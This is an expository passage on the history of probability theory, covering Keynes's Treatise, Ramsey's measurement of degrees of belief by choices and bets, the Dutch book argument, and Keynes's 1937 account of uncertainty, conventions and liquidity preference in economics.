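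Keynes compared the arrangement of probabilities to similarity between books. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco, or one in red calfskin, than one in blue calfskin. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calfskin book is more like it, because one has the same leather and the other has the same colour.

Keynes also gave a rule for when comparison is possible. If we add a single relevant fact to our evidence, the new probability is always comparable with the old one, but if we add one favourable fact and one unfavourable fact, it may not be. In the walker's case, the clouds raise the probability of rain and the high barometer lowers it, so there may be no answer to whether rain is now more or less probable than before.

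### When numbers arise

We can assign numbers to probabilities when we can divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, exactly one of which must be true. If certainty counts as 1 and there are *n* such alternatives, each has probability 1/*n*. But we must first show that the alternatives are equally probable. The traditional rule for this is the principle of indifference, which Knight rejected because it turns mere ignorance into equal chances. Keynes, who named the principle, thought it unsafe in its usual form but worth repairing.

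One of his examples, taken from the German writer Johannes von Kries, shows how the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that a kilogram of some substance fills between 1 and 3 litres. By the principle, the volume is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 litres as between 2 and 3. But we could also describe the substance by its density, which must lie between 1/3 and 1 kilogram per litre and is as likely, by the principle, to be above 2/3 as below it. A density of 2/3 corresponds to a volume of 1.5 litres, so the volume has a probability of 1/2 of lying between 1 and 1.5 litres. Since it has the same probability of lying between 1 and 2 litres, the probability that it lies between 1.5 and 2 must be zero, although nothing we know excludes it.

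Keynes added two conditions to the principle of indifference. The relevant evidence must have the same form for each alternative, and no alternative may divide into smaller alternatives of the same kind. The six faces of a die meet both conditions. Ranges of volumes fail the second, because any range contains smaller ranges, so the principle doesn't apply to them and the contradiction doesn't arise.

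Even the repaired principle depends on judgments for which there is no rule. We usually assume that a ball's colour has no bearing on whether someone draws it from an urn, but it matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person is using a magnet. Keynes also observed that the more evidence we have, the less likely it is to bear equally on every alternative. Exact probabilities are therefore most common in artificial games, which are very unlike a European war, his 1937 example of uncertainty.

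Some probabilities have no exact numerical value but can be given numerical limits. In chapter XV, Keynes cited Charles Darwin's remark about a conversation with the geologist Charles Lyell. Darwin thought he was no more likely to be right on nearly all points than to toss heads twenty times running. The chance of twenty heads is 1/2²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. This comparison set an upper limit on Darwin's chance of being right, though that chance had no exact value.

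Keynes also proved some general limits, mostly suggested by the work of the logician George Boole. If *x* has probability *p* and *y* has probability *q*, the probability that both are true is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at least *p* + *q* − 1. The lower limit holds because *x* can be true without *y* only when *y* is false, which has probability 1 − *q*, so the probability that both are true is at least *p* − (1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, that probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8. It would be 0.72 if *x* and *y* were independent, but the limits hold even when nobody knows how one bears on the other.

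Some later readers see the beginnings of imprecise probability in these pages, and *A new approach for imprecise probabilities* (2024) represents the umbrella case with intervals. Robert disagrees. In *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010), he finds in the chapter only a confusion between interval estimates and true probabilities. That criticism assumes that there is a true number inside the limits, which Keynes denied. Robert is more convincing when he says that Keynes made no practical use of the limits in the part of the book on statistics. Intervals also lose some of the comparisons Keynes wanted to make. The probability of rain given the season, and given the season and black clouds, might both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, yet the second is greater.

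### The weight of arguments

Knight thought that a person judges both the chance of success and how good that estimate is. Keynes drew a similar distinction, but about the evidence rather than the person's confidence. He thought that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the "weight" of an argument depends on the total amount of relevant evidence.

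He illustrated the difference with two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 from either urn, but the argument for 1/2 has more weight when we know the proportion. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In Broad's example, learning about the emetic makes death less probable and gives the argument more weight.

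Keynes denied that more weight makes a probability more likely to be correct, because 1/2 is the correct probability for both urns on the evidence given. So weight and probability don't reduce to a single probability, whereas Knight's two judgments did. Weight also differs from precision. Suppose a length is probably 5 metres, with smaller chances of 6, 7, 8 or 9. New evidence might exclude 6 and 7 and make 8 and 9 more likely than before. We would then know more about the length, but the likely values would be further apart.

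Keynes found it plausible that weight should affect what people do, but in chapter VI he could hardly think of a clear example and was not sure that it had much practical significance. One obvious use is as a reason to collect more evidence before acting. But at some point more evidence is not worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding when.

Broad wished that Keynes had explained why we prefer arguments with more weight, and suggested an explanation himself. He supposed that every event has a complete set of conditions that makes it certain to happen or certain not to. If we know only a few of these conditions, the missing ones could easily reverse a high probability, as the emetic did. If we know nearly all of them, a reversal is less likely. This explanation works well for the man who took arsenic but not for the urns, because learning that an urn is exactly half white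 brings us no closer to knowing the colour of the next ball.

Keynes came back to the question in chapter XXVI, where he criticised the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility. If some probabilities have no numbers, the calculation is often impossible. Even where it is possible, the rule takes no account of weight, or of risk, by which he meant here the danger of giving something up for nothing. He wrote down one formula that would allow for both. If *p* is the probability of a gain, *q* is 1 − *p* and *w* is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1, we could multiply the gain by

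*c* = 2*pw* / ((1 + *q*)(1 + *w*))

instead of by *p*. Suppose that a white ball wins £90, and that *w* is 1 for the urn with known contents and 1/2 for the other. The usual rule values a draw from either urn at £45. The formula values them at £30 and £20.

Keynes did not recommend the formula. Weight usually has no number, and he thought that choosing well might require a fresh judgment about the whole situation, which no function of *p* and *w* could replace. He said only that there was a good deal to be said for preferring, other things being equal, the course whose results we know most about. One can test whether people do prefer it, and Ellsberg's bets forty years later used a pair of urns very similar to Keynes's.

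### The first reviews

Broad called the *Treatise* the best work on the logical foundations of probability and said that he agreed with it in substance. He accepted that there are several series of probabilities, and joked that mathematicians had been glad to ignore any series they couldn't measure. He mostly criticized details, such as what he thought was an algebraic slip in Keynes's attack on the view that probabilities are frequencies.

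Statisticians had less use for the book. According to Robert, Harold Jeffreys reviewed it kindly in *Nature* in 1922, but in 1931 he objected to Keynes's refusal to admit that probabilities are numbers and therefore always comparable. Robert finds no advance in statistical method in the *Treatise* and reports that even sympathetic statisticians took none from it. Jeffreys accepted that probability is a relation to evidence but wanted it to have a number, while Ramsey doubted that there was any such relation to perceive.

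## Ramsey's reply: measuring belief by action

In his January 1922 review of the *Treatise*, Ramsey objected that no probability connects "my carpet is blue" with "Napoleon was a great general", although one of Keynes's axioms seemed to allow for one. The objection does little damage because, as Gerrard (2023) points out in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, Keynes accepted elsewhere in the book that some pairs of propositions have no probability. Ramsey also thought it obvious that a probability might have a number that people can't find because their logical insight is imperfect. Keynes had ruled this out by making probability relative to human powers.

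In his private notes Ramsey wrote more bluntly that there are no such relations. At the end of the month Keynes wrote to Broad that Ramsey and other young men in Cambridge were "quite obdurate". He admitted that they could raise some very damaging criticisms, but was very confident that they were wrong.

### The case against logical relations

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) said publicly what he had written in his notes, that he did not perceive Keynes's relations and suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about which relation connects any two propositions. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, notes that this is a psychological argument. Ramsey's own failure to perceive the relations proves little, and Keynes had already said that some people perceive them better than others, but the disagreement is harder to explain away.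 People know the general laws of addition and multiplication for probabilities but hardly any particular instances, which Ramsey compared to a world where everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether an object was round or square.

Ramsey added that people do not agree about probabilities where Keynes's theory predicts they should. Logical relations should be easiest to see between simple propositions, such as "This is red" and "That is blue", yet nobody claims to know what probability one of these gives the other. Everyone agrees that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but nobody can state exactly what evidence this probability depends on. Keynes had a partial answer about the coin, since people can see that their evidence favours neither side without having to list all of it, but he had no such answer about the colours. Ramsey thought that people estimate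 a probability by imagining that one proposition is all they know and guessing how confident they would be in the other. They may then correct the guess by asking what a wise man would think, but they start from their own belief.

Ramsey also thought that Keynes contradicted himself. Keynes usually held that a single objective relation connects the evidence to the conclusion, whether or not anyone perceives it. If so, people who can't perceive it don't know how strongly to believe the conclusion. But Keynes also wrote that the rational degree of belief depends on the logical relations people are able to grasp. Ramsey thought this suggested a more plausible theory, in which ordinary logical relations justify beliefs. For example, a thousand instances of a generalisation might justify some degree of belief in the next instance. He rejected this theory too, because any decision about which relations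 justify which degrees of belief would be arbitrary.

Later in the essay Ramsey raised three further difficulties. Keynes could not explain why his relations should obey the laws of probability. His principle of indifference required logic to settle questions that belong to physics, such as how to divide the spectrum into equally probable bands. And because he derived reasonable beliefs from what a person knows for certain, he could not say what someone should believe on the basis of a doubtful memory.

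These objections all concern Keynes's logic. They would be just as strong if every logical relation had an exact number, and they don't show that any does.

Keynes pointed out that underwriters quote exact rates without exact reasons for them. Ramsey replied that this might only show that degrees of belief, which always have numbers, do not match Keynes's logical relations one to one. He imagined an instrument that could measure the strength of a belief as a galvanometer measures a current. Its readings would be numbers, but nobody would conclude from them that the logical relations had numbers too.

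His other argument was about induction. Suppose we want to know whether a round thing is red. If we have seen a billion other round things, all red, anyone who trusts induction will agree that the probability can be compared with numbers and is, for example, above 1/2. If we have seen none, Keynes might say that no such comparison is possible. There would then have to be a point as the instances accumulate, "say after 233 instances", at which the probability suddenly became comparable with a number, and Ramsey found this hard to believe. But if the probability had a number all along, it would also first pass 1/2 at some particular instance, and nobody finds that absurd. Keynes's partial order allows a series of non-numerical probabilities to meet the numerical series, so Ramsey's argument makes the view look odd but doesn't show a contradiction in it.

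Ramsey had to say how to measure a belief, because someone could accept every criticism of the logical relations and still think that many beliefs have no number.

### Readiness to act

It is easy to agree that 1 stands for full belief, 0 for full disbelief, and 1/2 for believing something exactly as much as its opposite, but Ramsey thought it much harder to say what a belief of 2/3 is. The Mohs scale of hardness gives diamond a 10 and the next hardest mineral a 9, but these numbers only rank the minerals. Lengths are different, because we can lay two rods end to end and require that the length of the whole be the sum of the two. Ramsey needed a similar procedure for beliefs, so that their numbers would do more than rank them.

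Ramsey considered measuring belief by the feeling of conviction that comes with it, but rejected the idea because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. He also thought that the only possible unit for a feeling is the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason to think that the step from 1/3 to 1/2 contains as many noticeable differences as the equal step from 2/3 to 5/6. Suppes considers this second objection too hasty, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a theory of measurement by such thresholds in 1921. Ramsey's better reason was that these feelings matter in practice only because of what they lead people to do.

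Ramsey therefore took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A person can hold a belief without acting on it or even thinking about it. Arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did. Similarly, a person's belief that the earth is round would guide them if the question came up. We can also measure a belief without knowing what it is made of, just as physicists measured electric currents by how far they deflected a needle while the nature of the current was still conjecture. Suppes accepts this comparison but thinks Ramsey was too easily satisfied by it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell regarded a current known only by its effects as something still to be explained, and Suppes thinks the same of beliefs.

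### The traveller at the crossroads

Ramsey's first worked example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of two roads is probably right. The traveller takes that road, then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The more confident the traveller is about the road, the shorter the distance worth walking to ask.

Let *r* be the value of reaching the right destination, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the trouble of walking *d* yards to ask. If the traveller's degree of belief in the road is *p*, carrying on without asking has an expected value of *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Asking leads to the right place for certain, and so has a value of *r* − *f*(*d*). If *d* is the greatest distance the traveller would be willing to go, the two values are equal, which gives *f*(*d*) = (*r* − *w*)(1 − *p*), or

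*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*)/(*r* − *w*)

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to the traveller, the wrong one is worth 40, and every 50 yards walked across the fields to ask reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the traveller would go at most 600 yards, *f*(*d*) is 12 and *p* is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Carrying on is then worth (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 40) = 88, and asking someone 600 yards away is worth the same, 100 − 12 = 88. If the other person is half a mile (880 yards) away, asking is worth only 82.4, so the traveller should carry on. A traveller who thought the two roads equally likely to be right would go up to 1,500 yards to ask, and one who was certain of the road would not go at all.

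Calculating the degree of belief requires knowing the values. If the wrong destination were worth −20 instead of 40, the same limit of 600 yards would mean a degree of belief of 0.9. The formula also assumes that the other person knows the way and that the traveller maximises expected value. Ramsey proposed this last assumption as a law of psychology and wrote that his definition of degree of belief presupposed it.

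### Why money measures badly

The usual way to measure a belief was to offer the person a bet. According to Armendt (2003), in *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*, the probability is calculated from the least favourable bet the person will accept, by dividing the stake by the stake plus the prize. The French mathematician Émile Borel had suggested this method in a 1924 review of Keynes's *Treatise*, though it is unclear whether Ramsey knew of Borel's suggestion.

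Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, mainly because an extra pound matters less to people the more they have. Suppose a man has £100, believes something to degree 1/2, and has utility equal to the square root of his wealth. He would want a prize of about £67 before risking £50, so the rule would put his degree of belief at 50/117, or 0.43. If he risked only £1, he would want a prize of just over £1, and the rule would give 0.499. Small stakes therefore reduce the error, but Ramsey noticed that people may not bother to bet when so little is at stake.

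Some people also enjoy the excitement of betting, and others dislike it. The offer of a bet may itself change what a person believes, just as putting a charge into an electric field to measure it can disturb the field. For example, a man may start to doubt that a horse will win when a stranger offers him generous odds on it.

### From a coin to any belief

To avoid using money as the measure, Ramsey had to measure value and belief together without already having a measure of either, and he began with belief. He called a proposition ethically neutral for a person if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true always have the same value for that person. (A compound proposition is neutral if all its simple parts are.) "Ethically" is a little misleading, because by good and bad he meant only what the person wants or wants to avoid. For most people, it is neutral whether a coin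 in another room has landed heads. A woman whose brother is sick is unlikely to be neutral about his recovery, and she might turn down a holiday she would get only if he died, for reasons unrelated to how likely she thinks his death is.

Suppose that she would rather go to Venice than stay at home, and offer her a choice:

- Venice if the coin landed heads, home if tails
- home if the coin landed heads, Venice if tails

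If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the first option, and if she thought tails more likely, she would choose the second. If she has no preference, Ramsey said that she believes to degree 1/2 that the coin landed heads. We need to know only that she prefers Venice to home, not by how much. Suppes observes that Ramsey gave no sustained argument that any proposition meets these conditions, and instead took as his first axiom that such a proposition exists. A coin toss makes the axiom easy to accept, at least for people who can be indifferent between the two options.

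The coin can then measure value. Ramsey said that the difference in value between *α* and *β* equals the difference between *γ* and *δ* if the person is indifferent between "*α* if heads, *δ* if tails" and "*β* if heads, *γ* if tails". The reason is that if each side of the coin counts for 1/2, then

½*α* + ½*δ* = ½*β* + ½*γ*, and so *α* − *β* = *γ* − *δ*

Suppose the woman is indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a toss of the coin for Venice or home. Paris must then be halfway between Venice and home in value, so if we call home 0 and Venice 100, Paris is 50. If she is also indifferent between a certain trip to Brighton and a toss for Paris or home, Brighton is 25. We can keep halving the gaps indefinitely, because one of Ramsey's axioms is that there is always something exactly halfway between two values. The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

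Now we can measure her belief in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Brighton and an option that gives her Venice if the Liberals win the next election and home if they do not. In general, if *α* for certain is as good to her as *β* if *p* is true and *γ* if it is false, Ramsey defined her degree of belief in *p* as

(*α* − *γ*)/(*β* − *γ*)

Here that is (25 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 1/4. If we had called home 32 and Venice 212, Brighton would have been 77, and the answer would have been 45/180, which is still 1/4.

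The election doesn't have to be ethically neutral, but if the woman cares about it, *β* must be the value she places on Venice and a Liberal victory together. Ramsey therefore assumed that for any value there is a possible world with that value in which *p* is true, and another in which *p* is false. This is easy to imagine for an election, because a worse hotel could make up for a better government. It is much harder for a European war, since the method may require a world at war that she values as much as a pleasant year of peace. The assumption is even more strained for bets on catastrophe.

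The laws of probability follow from these definitions. To measure the woman's belief that the Liberals will not win, we swap *β* and *γ* in the first ratio and get (*α* − *β*)/(*γ* − *β*), which equals (*β* − *α*)/(*β* − *γ*), or 3/4. The two ratios add up to (*β* − *γ*)/(*β* − *γ*), which is 1 whatever the values are. Ramsey derived the multiplication law in a similar way, using bets that are called off unless some condition is met.

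Zappia (2026) writes in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* that Ramsey's way of measuring value resembled the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, but was more general. They used lotteries with known probabilities, whereas Ramsey needed only a coin about which the person had no preference. Economists took almost no notice of Ramsey's method for over twenty years.

### Losing whatever happens

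Ramsey gave a second and quicker argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. If someone's did not, "a cunning better" could arrange a set of bets that the person would accept and would lose on whatever happened. Philosophers now call this a Dutch book. Ramsey didn't work out an example, but suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. This person regards £7 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and £5 as a fair price for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. If the bettor sells them both tickets, they pay £12 and get back £10 whether or not it rains.

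| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for £7 | +£3 | −£7 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for £5 | −£5 | +£5 |
| Total | −£2 | −£2 |

If the two numbers added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy the tickets instead. At 0.3 and 0.5, the person would sell them for £3 and £5 and then have to pay out £10. When the numbers add up to exactly 1, neither method guarantees the bettor a profit.

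Most people never meet a cunning bettor, and those who do can walk away. Armendt therefore follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the Dutch book as a dramatic device for revealing a fault already in the beliefs. Two tickets that together pay £10 in any weather are the same thing as £10. The person in the example would pay £12 for the two tickets, but surely would not pay £12 for a ten-pound note. Ramsey said that such a person's choices would depend on exactly how the options were offered, which he called absurd.

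Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, like the laws of logic. They determine which expectations are consistent with one another, but not how strongly to expect a white ball from an urn, just as logic does not determine whether to believe a premise. Ramsey could therefore dispense with the principle of indifference. He also gave up what Keynes had most wanted, because on his account two people with the same evidence may hold quite different degrees of belief without either making a mistake.

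De Finetti reached a similar theory independently. He defined probability by betting prices, without a scale of value, and in 1937 he published the Dutch book argument together with its converse, that nobody can make such a book against prices that obey the laws of probability. He also tried to derive probabilities without prices, using only judgments that one event is at least as probable as another. As Suppes describes, this attempt failed when Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a person's rankings can satisfy all of de Finetti's conditions even though no numerical probabilities agree with them. De Finetti did not yet know Ramsey's work when he wrote an essay on the Cambridge probabilists in 1938, and Zappia found that he first cited Ramsey in 1952.

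### Does everyone have a number?

Ramsey claimed only limited precision for his method. It assumed that people's desires and opinions completely determine what they do, a theory he admitted psychologists had universally discarded. He still thought the theory came fairly close to the truth, especially in "our self-conscious or professional life", and that it remained useful, as Newton's mechanics does although physicists know it is false. He left the mathematics unfinished because completing it would be like working out to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. He compared a degree of belief to the time interval between two events, which, since Einstein, has no exact meaning until we say how to measure it. Different ways of measuring the same belief might give slightly different answers, but for some beliefs the differences would be large.

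Ramsey's more far-reaching concession concerns the ratio that defines the woman's belief about the election, which has to be the same for every set of outcomes. It was 1/4 with Venice and home as the prizes, so if the prizes are Paris and home, she should value the option at 12.5. If she values it at 20 instead, her degree of belief would be 0.4. Ramsey wrote that so far as the axiom of consistency is false, the notion of a degree of belief "becomes invalid". He did not say that one of the two answers must be the true one. He thus showed that a person who meets his axioms has numerical degrees of belief, but left open how many people meet them. Savage's theorem of 1954 is conditional in the same way, and people make choices about Ellsberg's urns that violate its axioms.

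The axioms require strong assumptions, some of which Armendt lists: each belief has one precise strength, that strength does not change with the stakes, and the person has preferences among a huge range of imaginary gambles. For example, a sailor's degree of belief in an afternoon storm has to be the same whether the worst outcome is a wet coat or drowning. The sailor will naturally be more careful when the risk is drowning, but the theory must explain this entirely by how bad it is to drown.

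The axioms also exclude Keynes's walker, who sees black clouds and a high barometer and can't say whether rain is more likely than not. Suppose we offer the walker £10 if it rains or £10 if a fair coin lands heads, and the walker can't choose. Ramsey would conclude that the walker values the two options equally, and so believes to degree 1/2 that it will rain. But if the walker did value them equally, raising one prize to £10.10 should make the walker prefer that option. If the walker still can't choose, the options were not equal in value, and the method gives no number for the belief.

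The Dutch book argument doesn't supply the missing number either. Suppose the walker will pay up to £6 for the ticket on rain but sell one only for £8 or more. For the ticket on no rain, the limits are £2 and £4. A bettor who sells the walker both tickets receives at most £8 and pays out £10, and one who buys both pays at least £12 and gets £10 back. So a bettor can't guarantee that the walker loses, even though the walker has no single price for either ticket. Ramsey's argument works against people who will trade in both directions at one price, and he said that having a definite degree of belief implies being willing to do this.

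Ramsey also argued that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". People who go to the station are betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they did not believe it strongly enough. This makes betting seem much less artificial, but as with taking an umbrella, the choice usually gives only a lower bound on the probability.

Readers still disagree about whether Ramsey meant to describe people or to advise them. Zappia reports that the philosopher D. H. Mellor warned against taking the theory as prescriptive, because Ramsey offered it as a useful approximation to how people behave, while economists have mostly read it as a standard of rational choice. The descriptive reading depends on evidence that people choose in this way. If the theory is advice, people who have numerical degrees of belief should make them consistent, but a further argument is needed to show that everyone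 ought to have them.

Ramsey deprived Keynes of one good argument. In 1921, Keynes could say that nobody had proposed even an impractical method for finding the missing numbers. Ramsey proposed one in 1926, but it derived the numbers from a person's preferences, while Keynes had been looking for them in the evidence.

### What Keynes yielded

In May 1926 Keynes wrote to F. M. Urban, the German translator of the *Treatise*, that much of the book was unsatisfactory and that the final theory might differ considerably from his. Gerrard takes the letter as a sign that Keynes had accepted Ramsey's main distinction between consistent beliefs and true ones. That seems too strong, because Keynes described the students he most respected as reluctant to give up some kind of frequency theory, whereas Ramsey argued in "Truth and Probability" that partial belief is a separate subject from frequencies.

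Keynes gave his considered answer in a 1931 review of the essays that Richard Braithwaite had edited after Ramsey's death (reprinted in *Essays in Biography* two years later). He agreed that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping our degrees of belief consistent, and so belongs to formal logic. He also agreed that the degrees of belief we start from are part of our human make-up, perhaps given to us by natural selection, and are more like perception and memory than like logic. "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right", he wrote.

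Keynes didn't think that Ramsey had distinguished rational degrees of belief from belief in general. Ramsey knew that consistency was not enough, since a man could be consistent and almost certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow. In the last part of the essay he therefore proposed judging the habits by which people form their beliefs. Someone who expects thunder after lightning has a good habit if the strength of the expectation is close to the proportion of flashes followed by thunder. Induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, is a good habit because it mostly leads to true opinions. Ramsey admitted that this defence of induction was itself inductive, but he did not think it a vicious circle. Keynes replied that calling induction a useful mental habit does not fully explain it.

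Keynes said nothing about measuring beliefs by bets, which is partly why scholars still disagree about how far he changed his mind. Gerrard sets out their positions. Braithwaite thought in 1972 that Keynes had come to agree that probability concerns degrees of belief, and that he might have had some sympathy for a restricted version of the betting method. Bateman argued in 1987 that Keynes did adopt a subjective theory, then changed his mind again around 1938, when he also accepted frequencies for physical phenomena. Carabelli dismissed the passage in 1988 as lip-service. O'Donnell has argued that Keynes granted only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms, without accepting the axioms. Runde took a middle position in 1994, arguing that Keynes gave up the logical relations but still believed in probabilities without numbers. Gerrard himself thinks the debate is too narrow, because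 he sees Ramsey's main influence in Keynes's later philosophy, especially Keynes's interest in vague knowledge.

O'Donnell's interpretation is hard to square with the text. Just before he yielded, Keynes described Ramsey as holding that probability is concerned with degrees of belief and not with objective relations between propositions, which is much more than a point about what follows from some axioms. Runde's interpretation fits both the passage and Keynes's silence, although silence is weak evidence in a short review of a book that was largely about other things. Keynes's 1937 article doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Someone who still accepted probabilities without numbers could well have denied, as Keynes did there, that there was any scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war, whether or not he had given up logical relations.

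## Keynes's "We simply do not know" and what economists made of it

Keynes published *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed four discussions of the book that November, and Keynes replied in February 1937 with the article that contains "We simply do not know." He said little about the detailed criticisms and mostly restated his basic ideas, above all that earlier economists had treated the future as far more calculable than it is.

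### From roulette to the price of copper

Keynes accused these economists of supposing that people could calculate every risk as an insurance company does. He thought this assumption might work in an economy where people consumed goods soon after making them. But people accumulate wealth for results that may be decades away, and they usually have only the vaguest idea what those results will be.

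Keynes's examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in society in 1970. He considered the weather only moderately uncertain and life expectancy only slightly so. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and neither was the draw that decided which Victory bonds the government would repay.

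Keynes gave no reasons for the individual examples, but a shortage of data can't fully explain why the answers were unknown. Merchants had recorded copper prices for generations, but the price in 1957 would depend on mines, machines and perhaps wars that did not yet exist, so the old records might be no guide. An invention usually becomes obsolete because of another invention, which nobody has made yet. Roulette is different because next year's wheel will work like this year's.

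Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, contrasts these degrees of uncertainty with Knight's division of everything into risk or uncertainty. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Knight also thought that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree.

It is less clear what Keynes denied when he said that nobody had a scientific basis for a "calculable probability" of these things. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, suggests that "calculable" may mean only "numerical". A merchant who could not calculate the chance of a European war might still have judged it greater in 1937 than in 1927, and Keynes's *Treatise* allowed for such comparisons. "We simply do not know" seems to rule them out, but Keynes may just have been writing forcefully.

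In the next sentence he wrote that people have to act anyway, so they do their best to overlook "this awkward fact" and behave exactly as if they had done a "good Benthamite calculation", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who proposed adding up pleasures and pains. Keynes went on to ask how people manage this. He did not conclude from the missing probabilities that they would be paralysed, or that their choices would look odd to an observer.

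### Three conventions

Keynes described three techniques that let people save face as rational economic men. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience justifies. They assume that current prices and output reflect a correct view of the future. Knowing that their own judgment is worthless, they also copy the majority, who may be better informed. For example, the owner of a copper mine might assume that demand for copper will stay at today's level, accept the stock market's valuation of the mine, and expand because other owners are expanding.

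Keynes had discussed such conventions at greater length in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He wrote that people's knowledge of what a railway, a copper mine or an Atlantic liner will earn in ten years "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". He also denied that this ignorance justifies the convention that things will stay as they are. The argument would be that an ignorant person is as likely to guess too high as too low, so the present value is a fair average. Keynes answered that equal probabilities based on ignorance lead to absurdities, as he had shown in the *Treatise* with the kilogram of unknown volume.

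The convention also makes shares safer for an investor to hold. If other people will go on valuing shares in much the same way, the investor needs to worry only about the news of the next few weeks, and can sell if it is bad. Holding shares for ten years can then be fairly safe, because each short period within the ten years is fairly safe. The country as a whole can't do this, because investors can't all sell at once and nobody can turn a railway back into money. Keynes compared the investor to a farmer who could look at his barometer after breakfast, take his capital out of farming at ten, and reconsider later in the week.

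Beliefs based on so little evidence can change suddenly. An insurer with records of 10,000 buildings will hardly alter its rates after one more fire, but someone who has copied the neighbours' opinion has no reason to keep it when the neighbours change theirs. Keynes gave comic examples of small causes with large effects. People said that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits are seasonally high, and a bank holiday might add several million pounds to the market value of Britain's railways.

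Keynes thought that well-informed professionals had good reasons not to correct such mistakes. Suppose an investor can buy a share for 25 and believes it is worth 30. If he also expects the market to value it at 20 in three months, it makes sense to wait. Professional investment is therefore like a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A competitor should choose the faces he expects the others to expect everyone to choose, rather than those he finds prettiest or even those he thinks most people find prettiest. The outcome depends on everybody's guesses about everybody else, and there may be no independent fact that makes a guess right. In the *Daily Express* contest that Keynes discussed in the *Treatise*, by contrast, the outcome depended on one judge's taste.

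Keynes did not think this happened all the time. He warned against concluding that "everything depends on waves of irrational psychology", since long-term expectations are often steady. Some investments also depend little on the distant future. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, £100 due in twenty years is worth only about £38 today, so the returns of the next few years may matter most. The owner of a building can pass much of the risk to a tenant through a long lease, and a public utility with a monopoly can set rates that practically guarantee part of its return.

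### "Very uncertain" and "very improbable"

Near the start of chapter 12, Keynes wrote that it would be foolish to attach great weight to matters that are very uncertain. He explained in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and referred to the *Treatise*'s chapter on the weight of arguments. Throwing twenty heads in a row is very improbable, but anyone can calculate the chance exactly. It may be very uncertain whether a new patent medicine will still sell in ten years, even if continued sales are not improbable.

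The distinction affects what people pay attention to. They rely on facts they feel sure of, such as this year's sales, even when facts nobody knows would be more relevant. It also affects how much they invest. Keynes thought long-term decisions depend on the most probable forecast and on how likely people think it is to turn out quite wrong. He said businessmen always watch this "state of confidence" closely, while economists had discussed it only in general terms.

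Keynes attributed most decisions with distant consequences to "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to do something rather than nothing. Even when a firm is confident in its forecast, that may not be why it builds a factory. Keynes thought firms only pretend to themselves that the figures in their prospectuses drive their decisions, and that their calculations were only a little more exact than those behind an expedition to the South Pole.

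This is hard to reconcile with Keynes's 1937 statement that people behave *exactly* as if they had calculated. He suspected that investments had on average disappointed the hopes behind them, even in periods of progress. A founder who calculated soberly might therefore never have started the business. The 1937 statement is best read as describing how such decisions look from outside. It doesn't show that people would have made the same decisions if they had known the probabilities.

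### From distrust to unemployment

Keynes began his theory of employment by asking why anyone "outside a lunatic asylum" would store wealth as cash, which earns nothing, when almost any other form of wealth earns interest or profit. He answered that holding money calms people who distrust their own forecasts. Their desire to hold it reflects the degree of that distrust, and the rate of interest is the premium they require to part with it.

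When people become more nervous, they can't all hold more cash, because there is hardly any more to be had. The price of everything else falls instead. Suppose bonds that pay £4 a year for ever sell for £100 each, a return of 4 per cent. If many owners want to sell, the price falls until enough of them decide to keep their bonds. At £80, the return is 5 per cent. Keynes called this desire for cash liquidity preference, and argued that changes in it show up mainly in the rate of interest rather than in the size of people's hoards.

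A higher interest rate makes new factories less attractive. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 to build and people expect it to earn £50 a year indefinitely. At 4 per cent those earnings are worth £1,250, so somebody will build it. At 5 per cent they are worth £1,000, and the builder gains nothing. If people also come to expect only £40 a year, the factory is worth £800 and nobody builds it. Keynes saw no reason why one of these changes should offset the other. The events that make people gloomy about future earnings also tend to make them want cash.

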